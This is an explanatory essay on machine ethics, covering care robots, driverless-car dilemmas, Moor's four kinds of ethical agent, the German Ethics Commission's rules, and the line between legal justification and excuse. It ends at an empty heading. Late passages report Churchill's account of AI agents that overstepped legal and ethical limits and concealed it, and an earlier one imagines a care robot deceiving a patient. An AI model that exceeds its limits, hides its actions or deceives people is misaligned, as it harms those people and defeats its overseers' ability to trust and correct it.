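# Machine ethics: programming autonomous systems to follow moral and legal norms

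## What is machine ethics?

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines follow moral and legal norms when no human directs each of their actions. It draws on philosophy, computer science and law, and some writers call it machine morality, artificial morality or computational ethics. It deals with autonomous systems, which are machines that select their own actions in operation, such as a robotic vacuum cleaner that finds its own way around a room. Calling a machine autonomous in this sense implies nothing about free will.

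Computer ethics, an older field, deals with what people do with computers, such as hacking, copying software or prying into private data. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson distinguish it from machine ethics in *Machine Ethics* (2011), a collection of essays they edited. In computer ethics, the machine is only a tool, and people are always responsible for avoiding misuse. In machine ethics, designers give the machine itself principles, or a procedure for finding them, so that it can deal with moral problems. The Andersons think this matters in practice because people cannot supervise a machine's every move without losing the benefit of having it work alone.

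How hard it is to program a machine to follow moral and legal norms depends on the machine. A cash machine can do only a few things, so its designers can list them all beforehand and add a safeguard to each. The designers of a robot that looks after an old person at home cannot do that, so they need a decision rule, a procedure that takes a described situation and returns an action or a set of permitted actions. The rule has to give tolerable results even in situations that the designers did not foresee.

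### A care robot and an automated car

The Andersons describe a demonstration video of a small mobile robot that only sets and gives reminders. The robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medicine, then asks to see the empty pillbox and lectures her on the medicine's importance. A relative watches over the Internet, and nothing in the video indicates that the woman knows. The robot also says it will remind her when her favourite programme starts. When it does, she has visitors and tells it to go away. It answers, "You don't love me anymore," and moves away, to the guests' delight. The Andersons object to nearly all of this. The lecture is paternalistic if the woman is a competent adult. The relative's watching seems to invade her privacy, and the robot's parting line encourages her to expect affection that the machine cannot give.

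A more capable care robot would face harder versions of the same problems. Misselhorn (2022) lists some of them in *Artificial Moral Agents*: how often and how insistently to remind someone to eat, drink or take a medicine, and whether and when to alert relatives or a medical service if the person has not moved for a while. These decisions set the person's privacy and right to run their own life against their health and their family's worry.

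The other standard example is the driverless car. Most public discussion of it concerns accidents in which someone will be harmed whatever the car does. In Misselhorn's version, a car that cannot stop must hit either a group of two elderly men, two elderly women and a dog, or a young woman with two small children. Vincent Müller, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, doubts that an actual car will ever face such a choice. The common moral problems of driving are speeding, risky overtaking and following too closely, and traffic law already covers the vast majority of them.

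### Moral norms and legal norms

A norm is a standard that says what must, may or must not be done. A moral norm is supposed to bind people whether or not any authority has enacted it. A legal norm belongs to a legal system, whose officials apply it. The two often agree, as they do on murder, but not always. The United States' Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made it a crime to shelter a person who had escaped from slavery, and hardly anyone today would say that those who did so acted wrongly. Someone who promises to visit a dying friend and then doesn't bother to go has acted wrongly but not illegally.

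Both kinds of gap between law and morality occur in machines. The care robot probably breaks no law when it plays on a lonely woman's feelings to amuse her guests. Now suppose a cyclist falls in front of the car, the oncoming lane is empty, and the car can miss the cyclist only by crossing a solid centre line, which traffic law forbids. Morally, the car should cross. In many countries a court would later accept the emergency as a justification, so law and morality would then agree, but the car's software has to produce a steering command long before any court considers the case.

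So a designer has to consider both moral and legal norms. Müller points out that programming a car to drive by the rules, rather than in the interest of its passengers, turns most of the problem into a standard one. The designer must still decide when the car should break the rules. In *Artificial Morality* (2005), an early statement of the field's aims, Allen, Smit and Wallach wanted AI systems to be sensitive to legality as well as ethics.

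### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

People mean very different things when they call a machine ethical. The philosopher James Moor sorted these meanings into four kinds, and most writers on the subject still start from his classification. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), gives these examples:

- An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose operation does people good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So do the robot jockeys that ride racing camels in Qatar, because they reduce the demand for child jockeys.
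- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Cash machines pay out the right sum and often cap daily withdrawals. Aircraft carry devices that warn the pilot of the ground or of another plane.
- An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical considerations and uses them in choosing what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor imagines a robot that distributes aid after a hurricane and decides whom to help first.
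- A *full ethical agent* does all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts that are about something). The ordinary adult human is the only clear example.

A single machine, such as the care robot, could move up through these categories as its program changed. In the video it is little more than an ethical impact agent. If its makers add a fixed limit of three reminders per dose, it becomes an implicit ethical agent, since the limit protects the woman although the program doesn't represent the reason for it. It would become an explicit ethical agent if the program represented the harm that a missed dose would do and her right to refuse, and used both to work out whether to remind her again, drop the matter or call a doctor. The Andersons compare this to a chess program, which represents the board position and the legal moves, and evaluates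 each move by how well it serves the aim of winning.

Most work called machine ethics aims at explicit ethical agents. Moor defends this aim partly on strategic grounds, arguing that such machines would be sophisticated enough to matter "but not so sophisticated that they might never exist", and that stopping at implicit agents would be settling for too little. Susan Leigh Anderson adds that people will accept a machine as ethical only if it can justify its actions by citing a principle it actually used, in language they can understand. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched for systems that are explicitly sensitive to ethical variables and found 49 papers describing 48 machines. Ordinary safety engineering is a far larger enterprise and produces millions of implicit agents, but its practitioners rarely call it machine ethics.

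The classification has weaknesses. Misselhorn doubts that machines of the first two kinds are agents, since any moral quality they have comes from their users or designers. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines a moral agent, so it is unclear whether an autopilot is one. A neural network that has learned to give acceptable answers, without any principle an engineer could identify, doesn't fit neatly into either the implicit or the explicit kind.

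Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen proposed a different scheme with two scales, one for a machine's autonomy and one for its sensitivity to moral considerations. In Misselhorn's examples, a hammer has neither, and a child safety lock has a little sensitivity but no autonomy. An autopilot has a good deal of autonomy and hardly any sensitivity, while MedEthEx, a program for teaching medical ethics, has a good deal of sensitivity and hardly any autonomy. This scheme is arguably more useful to an engineer, because the two properties vary separately. Moor's four kinds have nonetheless lasted, and Czyszczoń (2025) tested their usefulness against the European Union's AI Act.

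### Does the name stand for one idea?

Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, is skeptical of machine ethics on either of two readings. On the weak reading, a machine "has an ethics" if it merely behaves acceptably, which would include things that nobody would normally say have an ethics, since they do not reflect and may not even act. On the strong reading, machine ethics concerns artificial moral agents with responsibilities of their own, and there may be no such machines at present. Müller also suspects that some enthusiasts wrongly infer that machines need a machine ethics from the fact that they act in ethically relevant ways. Toasters can burn down houses, for example, but product safety already deals with that risk. He therefore gives machine ethics no extended discussion of its own.

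Usage in the field supports his view to some degree. Tolmeijer and colleagues use "machine ethics" for the effort to design and build machines that act ethically. Misselhorn calls that effort "artificial morality" and reserves "machine ethics" for the philosophical discipline that examines it, including whether anyone should attempt it.

Still, the dilemma is a weaker objection to the research than to the name "machine ethics". Explicit ethical agents fall between Müller's two readings. They do more than behave acceptably, because they use a representation of some norm to choose an action, but they need not be responsible for anything. There are better and worse answers to whether software should ever steer a car across a solid line, and by what decision rule, even if the car has no ethics in any sense that would satisfy a philosopher.

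### Three families of ethical theory

Philosophers usually sort the possible sources of a machine's moral norms into consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics.

Consequentialists judge an action by its results. In the best-known form of consequentialism, the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the right action is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone affected equally. A consequentialist care robot would estimate how much good another reminder is likely to do the woman's health, subtract the annoyance, and speak up if the balance is positive. Engineers tend to like this approach because it resembles the optimisation they already do. But an action's consequences continue indefinitely, so a complete calculation is impossible, and achieving the greatest total may require sacrificing one person for the rest.

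Duty-based ethics, or deontology, judges an action by whether it respects duties such as keeping promises or not lying, even when breaking them would bring better results. Immanuel Kant is its classic author. Some duties may hold without exception. Others are what W. D. Ross called prima facie duties, which bind unless a stronger duty outweighs them. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, match this to a distinction familiar to programmers, between hard constraints, which a program must never violate, and soft ones, which it may stretch to meet other goals. A speed limit could be either kind of constraint. For the care robot, the duty to respect a refusal and the duty to prevent harm are both plausible, but they conflict when the woman refuses a medicine she badly needs.

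Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, starts from character. Virtue ethicists consider what an honest, kind or patient person would do, and they hold that such a person sees what a situation calls for without consulting a rulebook. For example, a patient carer knows when to stop talking about pills. A programmer taking this approach would have to instil the right tendencies to react in a machine, with very little to write down as rules.

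### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

A second choice is how to put the norms into the machine. The field uses a distinction that Allen, Smit and Wallach drew in 2005. In top-down design, designers write the norms into the program. The designers of the care robot might program it to give three reminders and then telephone a nurse, or they might encode a whole ethical theory and have the program use it to rank its options. People can then inspect the norms. But the principles that philosophers offer often recommend incompatible actions, or none, and specific constraints work only in situations the designers predicted.

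In bottom-up design, the machine learns its norms from examples or feedback. Designers might collect several hundred situations in which experienced nurses did or did not repeat a reminder, and train a program to reproduce their judgement. Allen, Wallach and Smit liken this to the way children acquire a sense of morality, and worry that the process is not very reliable even in children.

Hybrid design combines principles set in advance with learning from cases. The Andersons prefer this approach. People would first specify several prima facie duties, as Ross did. Ross left no procedure for settling conflicts among these duties, so Susan Leigh Anderson proposes learning one by generalising from particular cases in which the right answer seems clear.

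### Where the field came from

The idea of building norms into a machine began in fiction. *A Question of Responsibility* (Waldrop, 1987) recounts that Isaac Asimov started writing robot stories in 1940 because he was tired of plots in which robots turn on their makers. He imagined engineers imprinting three laws on every robot brain. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. The laws are a plot device, and many of the stories are about how they go wrong. In one that the Andersons retold in Scientific American, bullies order a robot to take itself apart. The robot must obey, and it cannot defend itself without harming them. Moor adds that a robot that took the first law seriously might roam the world looking for harm to prevent.

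In the same 1987 article, the journalist Mitchell Waldrop used the term "machine ethics" and argued that intelligent machines embody values whether or not their programmers mean them to. Little came of it for some years. The field took shape at a symposium on machine ethics in Arlington, Virginia, on 4–6 November 2005. The Andersons chaired it with Chris Armen for the AAAI, the main American scientific society for artificial intelligence. The symposium's papers include one on Asimov's laws and one on the "Utilibot", a mobile robot based on utilitarianism. Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* followed in 2009 and the Andersons' collection in 2011.

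Most systems from those years were small programs written by hand for one narrow task. Many newer software agents run on language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing. They also absorb many norms from that writing that no designer chose. Their developers then try to adjust the result with further training and instructions in ordinary prose.

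## Why give a machine norms of its own?

Engineers have long kept machines from hurting people without giving the machines any norms. *Engineering Moral Machines*, by Fisher, List and colleagues, describes two ways to do this. Engineers either keep machines such as automated trains and factory arms in controlled environments, or build machines that can't do much, such as robotic floor cleaners. Neither works well for a driverless car or a care robot, which needs enough physical power to be useful and has to work among people.

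Machine ethicists conclude that such machines need norms of their own. Susan Leigh Anderson says in *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with both Andersons, that the main aim is to make autonomous systems behave ethically towards people and the secondary aim is to become clearer about ethics. Other writers hope that ethical machines would earn the public's trust, or act more consistently than people do.

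In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) reject each of the usual reasons for making such machines. They think safe design is enough and want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics until someone offers better reasons for making them. Formosa and Ryan answer them point by point in *Making Moral Machines*, but defend ethical machines only for some uses.

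### When there is no time to ask a person

The roboticist Matthias Scheutz has called morally competent robots "the only way to minimize human harm". Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that nobody has made dangerous machines safe by giving them moral competence before. Lawnmowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. If every machine that might harm someone needed moral reasoning, and leaking personal data counted as harm, an Internet-connected kettle would need it too.

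They also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls and uses the caller's speech and breathing to estimate whether there is a risk of a heart attack. Lives depend on the estimate, but the human operator decides what to do.

Formosa and Ryan agree about toasters and Corti, but their counterexample is a car that has to brake in an emergency, when there is no time to consult a human. Robbins later suggested confining such cars to special zones that have road signs they can read in any weather and exclude pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. Formosa and Ryan reply that this would leave everyone in danger from human drivers outside the zones, and that cars would still break down inside them and people and animals would still get in.

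This reply is partly right, but lack of time shows only that somebody must decide before the car sets off, and a designer can do that with a fixed rule. Formosa and Ryan themselves imagine a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number to maximise happiness. They class it as an explicit ethical agent, though it seems to have no ethical reasoning left to do. Susan Leigh Anderson similarly says in the interview that the people who write the rules for driverless cars are the ones making the life-and-death decisions.

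*Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) offers a better test of when a machine needs to reason about ethics. An automated factory may be very complicated, but if the only moral concern is to stop the machines whenever a person walks onto the floor, one rule is enough. Recognising the person is a hard problem, but a factual one rather than an ethical one. Ethical reasoning becomes useful when ethicists cannot write a complete rule and designers cannot list every possible situation in advance, a condition the paper calls moral complexity.

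### A patient who refuses medicine

The care robot passes this test. Suppose the woman it looks after refuses her evening tablet, which may be a vitamin or a heart drug. The robot can insist, report the refusal to a nurse or relative, or respect it. She may be refusing because the tablet makes her sick, because she wrongly believes she has already taken it, or because she has thought it over and decided the treatment isn't worth having.

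No safety limit settles what the robot should do. If safety were all that mattered, it should press her every time, whatever her reasons. Its designers could cap the reminders at three and then have it call a nurse, but choosing three rather than one or ten means judging how much her wishes count against her health. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would presumably rather leave the decision to the nurse. But whether to report her is itself in dispute, and she may have good reason to object, so a designer who makes the robot always report has already decided that question.

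Formosa and Ryan list two other situations in which safety is not enough. A machine may have to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robot distributing scarce medicines would. It may also be able to prevent harm that it isn't causing. For example, a robot built only to avoid causing harm wouldn't pull a drowning person out of a river.

So "ethical" means more than "safe", because it includes standards other than avoiding harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins can hardly deny this, since they complain that machine ethicists reduce ethics to safety. They also object to the word "moral" because it may lead buyers to believe that a robot cares about them. That warning is fair, given the robot that told a woman she didn't love it anymore. But if the machine were called a "safe robot" instead, its designers would still have to decide what it should do about the tablet.

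Part of the disagreement is about terminology. In a joint reply, Anderson, Neely and other machine ethicists (2019) count implicit ethical agents among the field's goals, and Formosa and Ryan interpret their opponents as wanting to build such agents. The two sides still disagree about whether the program itself should ever weigh moral considerations. A fixed limit treats a confused refusal and a considered one alike, so Formosa and Ryan seem to me to have the better case, provided the robot can tell the two apart.

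The same question arises when a machine refuses a person's orders. Some machine ethicists want robots that can prevent their own misuse. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins respond with the case of a woman who has been drinking at home when her partner attacks her. She runs to her car, but its breathalyser detects the alcohol and the engine won't start. They use the case to show how hard it is to define misuse. It does show this, but the breathalyser is an ordinary safety device, and the problem arises because it can't take anything except alcohol into account. Misselhorn considers letting people override such systems, but notes that this would defeat the purpose of preventing misuse.

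### Trust

Some defenders hope that built-in norms would calm public fears of robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people accept many things that are not acceptable, such as phones that track them. They also say machine ethicists are inconsistent when they argue that robots need norms because nobody can predict what such complex machines will do, and then ask the public to trust the machines.

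Formosa and Ryan concede much of this. People can trust a machine because it is predictable, or because they understand why it acts as it does, and built-in norms may strengthen one kind of trust while weakening the other. An ordinary bomb explodes when someone drops it, but a weapon with ethical constraints might not explode if it detects a child, which makes it harder to predict. A care robot might even deceive a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine. Formosa and Ryan conclude that trust is not an argument for or against ethical machines in general.

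Cave and colleagues offer a better argument, based on justified trust. Doctors can judge a program that recommends patients for one cancer treatment by its results. They have good reason to rely on it if fewer people die or suffer from untreated tumours and unnecessary treatment. A program that managed every treatment decision in a hospital would have to decide which patients come first, and there is no agreed measure of success for that. People would need to know its reasons, and these would have to reflect how it actually reached the decision. This supports giving some machines norms that they can cite, but only where results are a poor guide.

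### Consistency

Machines don't get tired or lose their temper. The computer scientist James Gips suggested in 1994 that a robot, unlike most people, could live as a moral saint. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that consistency is good only if the standard is right, and that philosophers disagree about whether moral truths exist and whether anyone can know them. Formosa and Ryan think a more modest comparison with human drivers is enough. A driver with a fraction of a second to react acts on instinct, while a self-driving car may have time to take moral considerations into account.

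However, consistency also means that a single fault can affect many more people. A nurse who is slightly too pushy about tablets affects only her own patients, but the same fault in a popular care robot would affect everyone who has one. Cave and colleagues therefore doubt that the minimum standard people accept from one another is good enough for machines. Machines also fail in situations where a person wouldn't, so their mistakes are harder to anticipate.

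The bioethicist Larry Churchill argues in *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?* (2026), an essay for the Hastings Center, that reasoning, however consistent, is not enough for ethics, which also takes emotion, imagination, memory and habit. Together these give a person an "ethical sensibility", which includes noticing that an ethical problem exists. A machine could excel at logic and still lack this sensibility. Churchill cites recent AI agents that overstepped legal and ethical limits and then hid what they had done. He thinks this suggests that any moral awareness they had amounted to seeking rewards and avoiding punishment.

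Susan Leigh Anderson answers part of this by arguing that a machine never needs to work out whether a situation is ethically significant, because it should check all its actions against its principle, however trivial. But the care robot would still have to notice that the woman is confused before it could apply a principle about confused patients. On the point about emotions, Formosa and Ryan reply that machines may not need emotions to judge well, even if people do. They may be right, but this is a conjecture about machines that nobody had built when they wrote.

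### Learning about ethics by programming it

Programmers have to be exact, so writing ethics into a program might expose gaps that philosophers have overlooked. The Andersons' best example concerns a patient who refuses treatment. They scored each option in a case from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the fullest satisfaction) on three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. Their program then derived a principle from cases with clear answers. A health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would even slightly violate the duty to avoid harm, or seriously violate the duty to do good. The Andersons believe that nobody had stated this principle before.

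Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason, since emotion and irrelevant details of a situation influence moral judgement. This would matter if the program modelled human psychology, but the Andersons wanted to know how a health worker ought to decide. A more serious difficulty is that the Andersons learned this without putting a robot in anyone's home. The argument therefore supports research, which the proposed moratorium would allow, but gives no reason to sell the machines.

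In *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here*, Scallan (2026) reports on a tutorial held in Manchester on 2 November 2026 alongside the third workshop on Formal Ethical Agents and Robots. Louise Dennis, who chaired the programme, recalled that only about five people came to the first workshop and said the community is now lively. Marcus Pivato spoke about expressing moral theories mathematically, and left open how an agent should revise its beliefs when it may be unaware of some possible outcomes. Radu Calinescu presented a method for turning what people expect of autonomous systems into precise rules that engineers can check.

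### The risks

Cave and colleagues think that the case for machine ethics is good enough to justify research, but that its risks could outweigh the benefits. One risk is that the machine simply fails. A robot that reasons perfectly will still go wrong if it doesn't detect the person it ought to protect, or if its developers trained it on bad examples.

Another risk is corruption by a malicious designer, a hacker or a coding error. Machines without ethical reasoning can be corrupted too, but Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield argue that the ethical component may be especially vulnerable. A corrupted machine that could give persuasive moral explanations might also convince people to accept what it did.

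The risk to human skill comes from what the economist Tim Harford calls the paradox of automation. An automatic system hides its users' incompetence and lets the skills they do have decay, then fails in an unusual situation, when they need those skills most. Harford's example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed after its pilots responded badly to a stall. Nurses who let a robot handle every patient who refuses a tablet may never learn when to press a patient and when to stop, and the robot will call them only for the hardest cases. Formosa and Ryan answer that people would still have plenty of moral decisions to practise on, and that it would be perverse to reject better decisions just to keep making worse ones. Both sides are guessing how much skill nurses would lose, since an analogy with flying cannot settle it.

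Finally, people may hold the machine responsible. Formosa and Ryan cite evidence that people already tend to blame robots. If a hospital blamed its robot for a missed dose, the manufacturer and the hospital's managers might escape responsibility. Misselhorn considers it a mistake to hold these machines responsible, because responsibility requires free will and intentionality, which they lack. Deciding who should be held responsible instead is partly a matter for law.

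Cave and colleagues describe an extreme case in which these risks combine. Machines do well at simple tasks, so officials give them harder ones, until nobody understands the machines' decisions and people are so out of practice that they no longer know what would count as a failure. A care robot that reminds patients to take their tablets is far less extreme, since any competent nurse can tell when it reminds them too often.

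## How does judging a case from outside differ from deciding it from inside?

Lawyers usually assess a decision after someone has made it. A judge who hears a case about a fatal crash can find out who died, what the driver could see and how many seconds the driver had, and must then decide whether to punish the driver. The judge takes the external perspective, the standpoint of someone who assesses another person's act in a particular case. The engineers who program an automated car take the internal perspective, the standpoint of someone who has to make the decision. They don't know which crashes the car will be in, if any, but their code will guide what it does in all of them.

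The words "internal" and "external" have two other uses in this field. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used them to distinguish people who accept a rule as a standard from those who merely note what happens to people who break it. A judge and an engineer may both accept the same rule, so Hart's distinction does not capture the difference between them. People who study machines also use the words to contrast the reasons that produced a behaviour with the behaviour an outsider can observe, which is a problem of evidence.

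### Two accidents from German criminal law

In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler described a driver who can no longer stop his car in time but can still steer it. There are people straight ahead, to the left and to the right, and none can get out of the way. Kohler asked whether a court could punish the driver for steering into one person when someone else would have died if he had kept going straight, and he answered "certainly not".

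Hans Welzel, a criminal lawyer, described a similar case in 1951. A goods wagon breaks loose on a steep mountain line and races towards a station where a passenger train is standing. A railway official sees that the collision will kill many people. At the last moment he switches the points and sends the wagon into the only siding, where some men are unloading another wagon. Three of them die, as he expected. Welzel argued that the official was not culpable.

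Both cases resemble the accidents that people imagine for driverless cars, but Kohler and Welzel were asking whether a court should punish one man for one act. The answer to that question gives a programmer little help. In Kohler's case, a court would presumably have acquitted the driver whichever of the three directions he took, because he could not avoid killing somebody. Acquittal settles the matter for the judge, but a programmer still has to decide which direction the car should take.

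### Justification and excuse

German criminal law has two grounds for not punishing someone for an act committed in an emergency. One is justification, which makes the act lawful. It applies when the interest the person protects substantially outweighs the one they interfere with, and the act is an adequate means of averting the danger. A car crossing a solid line to avoid a fallen cyclist is an easy example, since a life matters far more than a road marking.

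An excuse leaves the act unlawful but spares the person blame. Germany's statutory excuse covers people who avert a danger to life, limb or liberty from themselves, a relative or someone close to them. It does not apply if they could be expected to accept the danger, for instance because they caused it. Under its current wording, Welzel's official would not qualify because the passengers are strangers to him, but Welzel thought he deserved no blame.

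Programmers can use a justification because it works as a permission. For example, they can write that the car may cross the line if the oncoming lane is empty and the car would otherwise hit someone. They can get only a prohibition from "unlawful but not culpable". "Unlawful" means that nobody should do the act, while "not culpable" concerns a person who did it anyway, under pressure that anyone might have given in to. A programmer who follows the prohibition in Welzel's case lets the wagon hit the passenger train every time, although a court would have forgiven a person who diverted it.

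Fear and lack of time count in the official's favour, but the programmer who writes in the diversion had months to think and was in no danger. The machine feels no fear either. Similarly, a hospital may forgive a nurse who loses her temper at the end of a double shift and bullies a patient into swallowing a tablet, but forgiving her would not justify programming a care robot to bully patients.

### Rule 8 of the German Ethics Commission

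Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) ran into this problem when it drew up twenty rules for the federal transport ministry. The commission was chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, and included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car industry executives and a bishop. In Rule 8, it states that nobody can clearly standardise decisions between one human life and another, or program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". It gives three reasons, which are not equally good.

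One reason is that the right decision depends on facts nobody can foresee, including "unpredictable" behaviour by the people involved. But a program can use what its sensors report at the time, so its designers don't need a list of future crashes. They only have to settle how the answer should depend on the facts. The more serious difficulty is that the sensors may miss facts that matter. The commission noted that in 2017 no car had all the information needed to assess the consequences of an accident reliably.

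The commission also relies on the point about excuses. It says that a driver who killed someone in an emergency to save others would act unlawfully but would not necessarily be culpable. Courts make such judgements in retrospect and consider special circumstances, so engineers cannot readily turn them into general assessments made in advance. Even if better sensors gave a car perfect information about who would die, engineers could not derive an instruction for it from the excuse.

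Finally, a program is a general rule, whereas a verdict concerns one case. A judge who acquits Welzel's official settles little about the next official, who may have had time to shout a warning. The commission illustrates the danger of general rules with its own rule 7, which requires cars to accept damage to property if this prevents injury to people. The property might be a road tanker that spills its oil, or a part of the power grid on which a whole city depends. The commission adopted the rule anyway, because it is technically feasible and offers the greatest potential for reducing accidents in most cases. The commission was therefore willing to accept the drawbacks of a general rule when the rule did enough good. So the main reason why lives are different must be the point about excuses, rather than the generality of programs.

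Technical experts disagreed about how useful the commission's report was. In the Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor* (2017), Karsten Lemmer of the German Aerospace Center called it a very good framework for the necessary legal and social debates. Hermann Winner, a professor of automotive engineering in Darmstadt, found hardly any concrete programming guidance in it and gave rule 8 as an example. He agreed that nobody can prescribe the correct action in advance for every case, and added that people can assess only afterwards whether an algorithm has disadvantaged some group of victims.

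Both Winner and the commission want a public agency to investigate accidents involving automated vehicles, and the commission considers the problem in rule 8 perhaps the best reason to have one. Investigators would judge each crash afterward, and engineers could then change the general rule before the next crash. This is a sensible use of hindsight, although it doesn't help the people in the first crash.

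### What the commission calls an external decision

Elsewhere in its report, the Ethics Commission uses "external" in almost the opposite way. Its example is a car on a hillside road with several children playing ahead. A human driver could go over the cliff and die, or carry on and risk killing the children. In a highly automated car, the programmer or a self-learning machine would have to decide. The commission calls the programmer's choice an "external decision", even if it is ethically correct, because someone other than the driver makes it. That is accurate from the driver's standpoint, but the decision is internal for the designers, who have to make it.

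The commission fears that people would no longer make their own life-and-death decisions, and that the state might prescribe the correct choice. It also thinks that a programmer, who has to judge in general terms, misses what a driver grasps intuitively on the spot. These are fair worries about a passenger who would have chosen differently, but someone else decides for the children whether the choice is made by a driver or a programmer, and the programmer at least has time to think about them.

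### Rules for the public and rules for judges

The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen's *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984) helps explain why excuses are hard to program. It separates the rules that guide the public's behaviour from the rules that guide judges and other officials when they deal with the public. The distinction goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who pointed out that "Let no man steal" and an order to judges to have convicted thieves hanged are two different laws. They command different acts and address different people. Dan-Cohen calls the rules for officials "decision rules", but in machine ethics a decision rule is the procedure by which a machine chooses its action, so "rules for judges" is clearer.

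Dan-Cohen imagines that the public and officials live in separate soundproof rooms, a condition he calls acoustic separation, and that lawmakers send a separate message into each. He then considers duress, the defence of a person who commits a crime under a threat. Criminal lawyers have argued about this defence for centuries. Some think the law should be firmest when the temptation to commit a crime is strongest, while others think it unfair to punish people for yielding to pressure that their judges might have yielded to themselves.

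With soundproof rooms, lawmakers could satisfy both sides. They would tell the public not to commit crimes, without mentioning duress, and tell judges not to punish people who had given in to a serious threat. The public would obey as fully as possible, and the courts could still be merciful.

In reality, people hear about the duress defence, and some may resist a threat a little less because of it. Dan-Cohen describes this as a side effect that the judges' rule has on conduct. It is probably small among human beings, since few people think about case law while under threat. It would be much larger if engineers read that courts forgive a certain kind of killing and programmed a car to commit it, because every car with that software would then follow as policy what courts had forgiven in one frightened person.

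Paul Robinson, another criminal law scholar, draws a related distinction between two functions of criminal law: telling people in advance what they must not do, and deciding afterwards whether a violation deserves blame. Designers of autonomous systems need the rules stated in advance, because courts' statements about blame mostly concern how to treat a person who has already acted.

According to Dan-Cohen, you can't tell from a rule's wording whether it is meant for the public, officials or both. Lawyers have to work out which audience lawmakers would have chosen, given the purposes of the law. This creates a problem for machines that learn from examples. Dan-Cohen admits in a footnote that people in his imaginary world might guess the judges' rules from the pattern of their decisions. A program trained on verdicts could do the same. If courts usually acquitted people who had killed under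 a threat, it might learn that such killing is acceptable, unless its developers had marked which acquittals rested on a justification and which on an excuse.

Keeping judges' rules from the public is also open to a moral objection. *The Challenge of the Bad Man* (Plaxton, 2012) takes up Dan-Cohen's own concern that this secrecy is a kind of brutality towards citizens who obey only to avoid punishment, because it hides from them how officials will use their power. Machines may pose less of a problem, because the designers of a hand-written program can know all about excuses, publish what they know and still leave excuses out of the program. They need not deceive anybody, since the machine has no interest in knowing when a court would forgive it.

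### The bad man and the puzzled man

Some designers might prefer to consider only what courts will do. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised people who wanted to know only the law to look at it as a bad man would. The bad man does not care about his neighbours' ethical rules, but he wants to avoid paying money and going to jail, so he needs to know what the courts are likely to do. Holmes defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this view, a legal duty is only a prediction that a court will make a person suffer for doing or omitting certain things. Holmes recommended this perspective because he thought students would understand the law better if they stopped confusing it with morality.

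Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that Holmes had left out everyone who uses the law to find out what to do. Hart's "puzzled man" is willing to do what the law requires if someone will tell him what that is. An essay from the Mises Institute recalls Hart's example of a traffic light. An observer may treat a red light as a sign that drivers will probably stop, while a driver treats it as a signal to stop. Hart also distinguished a fine from a tax. The two may cost the same, and Holmes's bad man sees no difference between them, but only the fine is a response to a breach of duty.

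The driver who treats the red light as a reason to stop takes what Hart called the internal point of view. Shapiro's *What Is the Internal Point of View?* explains this as accepting a rule as a standard. People who accept a rule intend to follow it, criticise those who break it, regard such criticism as legitimate, and express it with words like "ought" and "wrong". They need not think the rule is morally good, since a judge, for example, might apply the law just for the salary.

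Shapiro also explains that taking Hart's internal point of view means accepting the law's rules, and that it is a common mistake to equate it with being an insider. The bad man is an insider, since he lives under the law and has to decide how to respond to it, but his point of view is external because he does not accept its rules. Hart's distinction therefore differs from the one between judging and designing, since the bad man takes an external point of view even when deciding in advance what he himself will do. A conscientious judge takes the internal point of view towards the rule she applies, although she is looking back at another person's act.

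Hart held that a legal system could not consist entirely of bad men, because at least the officials have to accept the rules that determine what counts as law. Deciding by prediction alone raises a related difficulty. A judge cannot settle a new question by forecasting her own decision. A programmer can forecast the judge's decision, but only with something to base the forecast on. Holmes's students had six hundred years of reports and statutes, whereas an engineer may be programming for a kind of accident that no court has considered.

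Plaxton doubts that Hart's reply shows much about real people. Hart never claimed that the citizens of any actual country think like the puzzled man, and he offered no evidence that they do. Hart also accepted that people who obey willingly need sanctions as a guarantee, because it would be foolish to submit to restraints that others could ignore without penalty.

These doubts concern human psychology, and they matter less for a machine whose makers can choose its decision rule. They can program a car to stop at a red light as a requirement, or they can enter the expected cost of a fine and let the car drive through whenever stopping would cost more. A car with the requirement still does not accept the rule in Hart's full sense, since it criticises nobody, but its program uses the rule as a standard rather than a forecast. Developers have less control when a machine learns its behaviour from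 rewards. Larry Churchill suspected that recent AI agents were only seeking rewards and avoiding punishment, which would mean that their developers had, in effect, accidentally trained a bad man.

### Programming for liability

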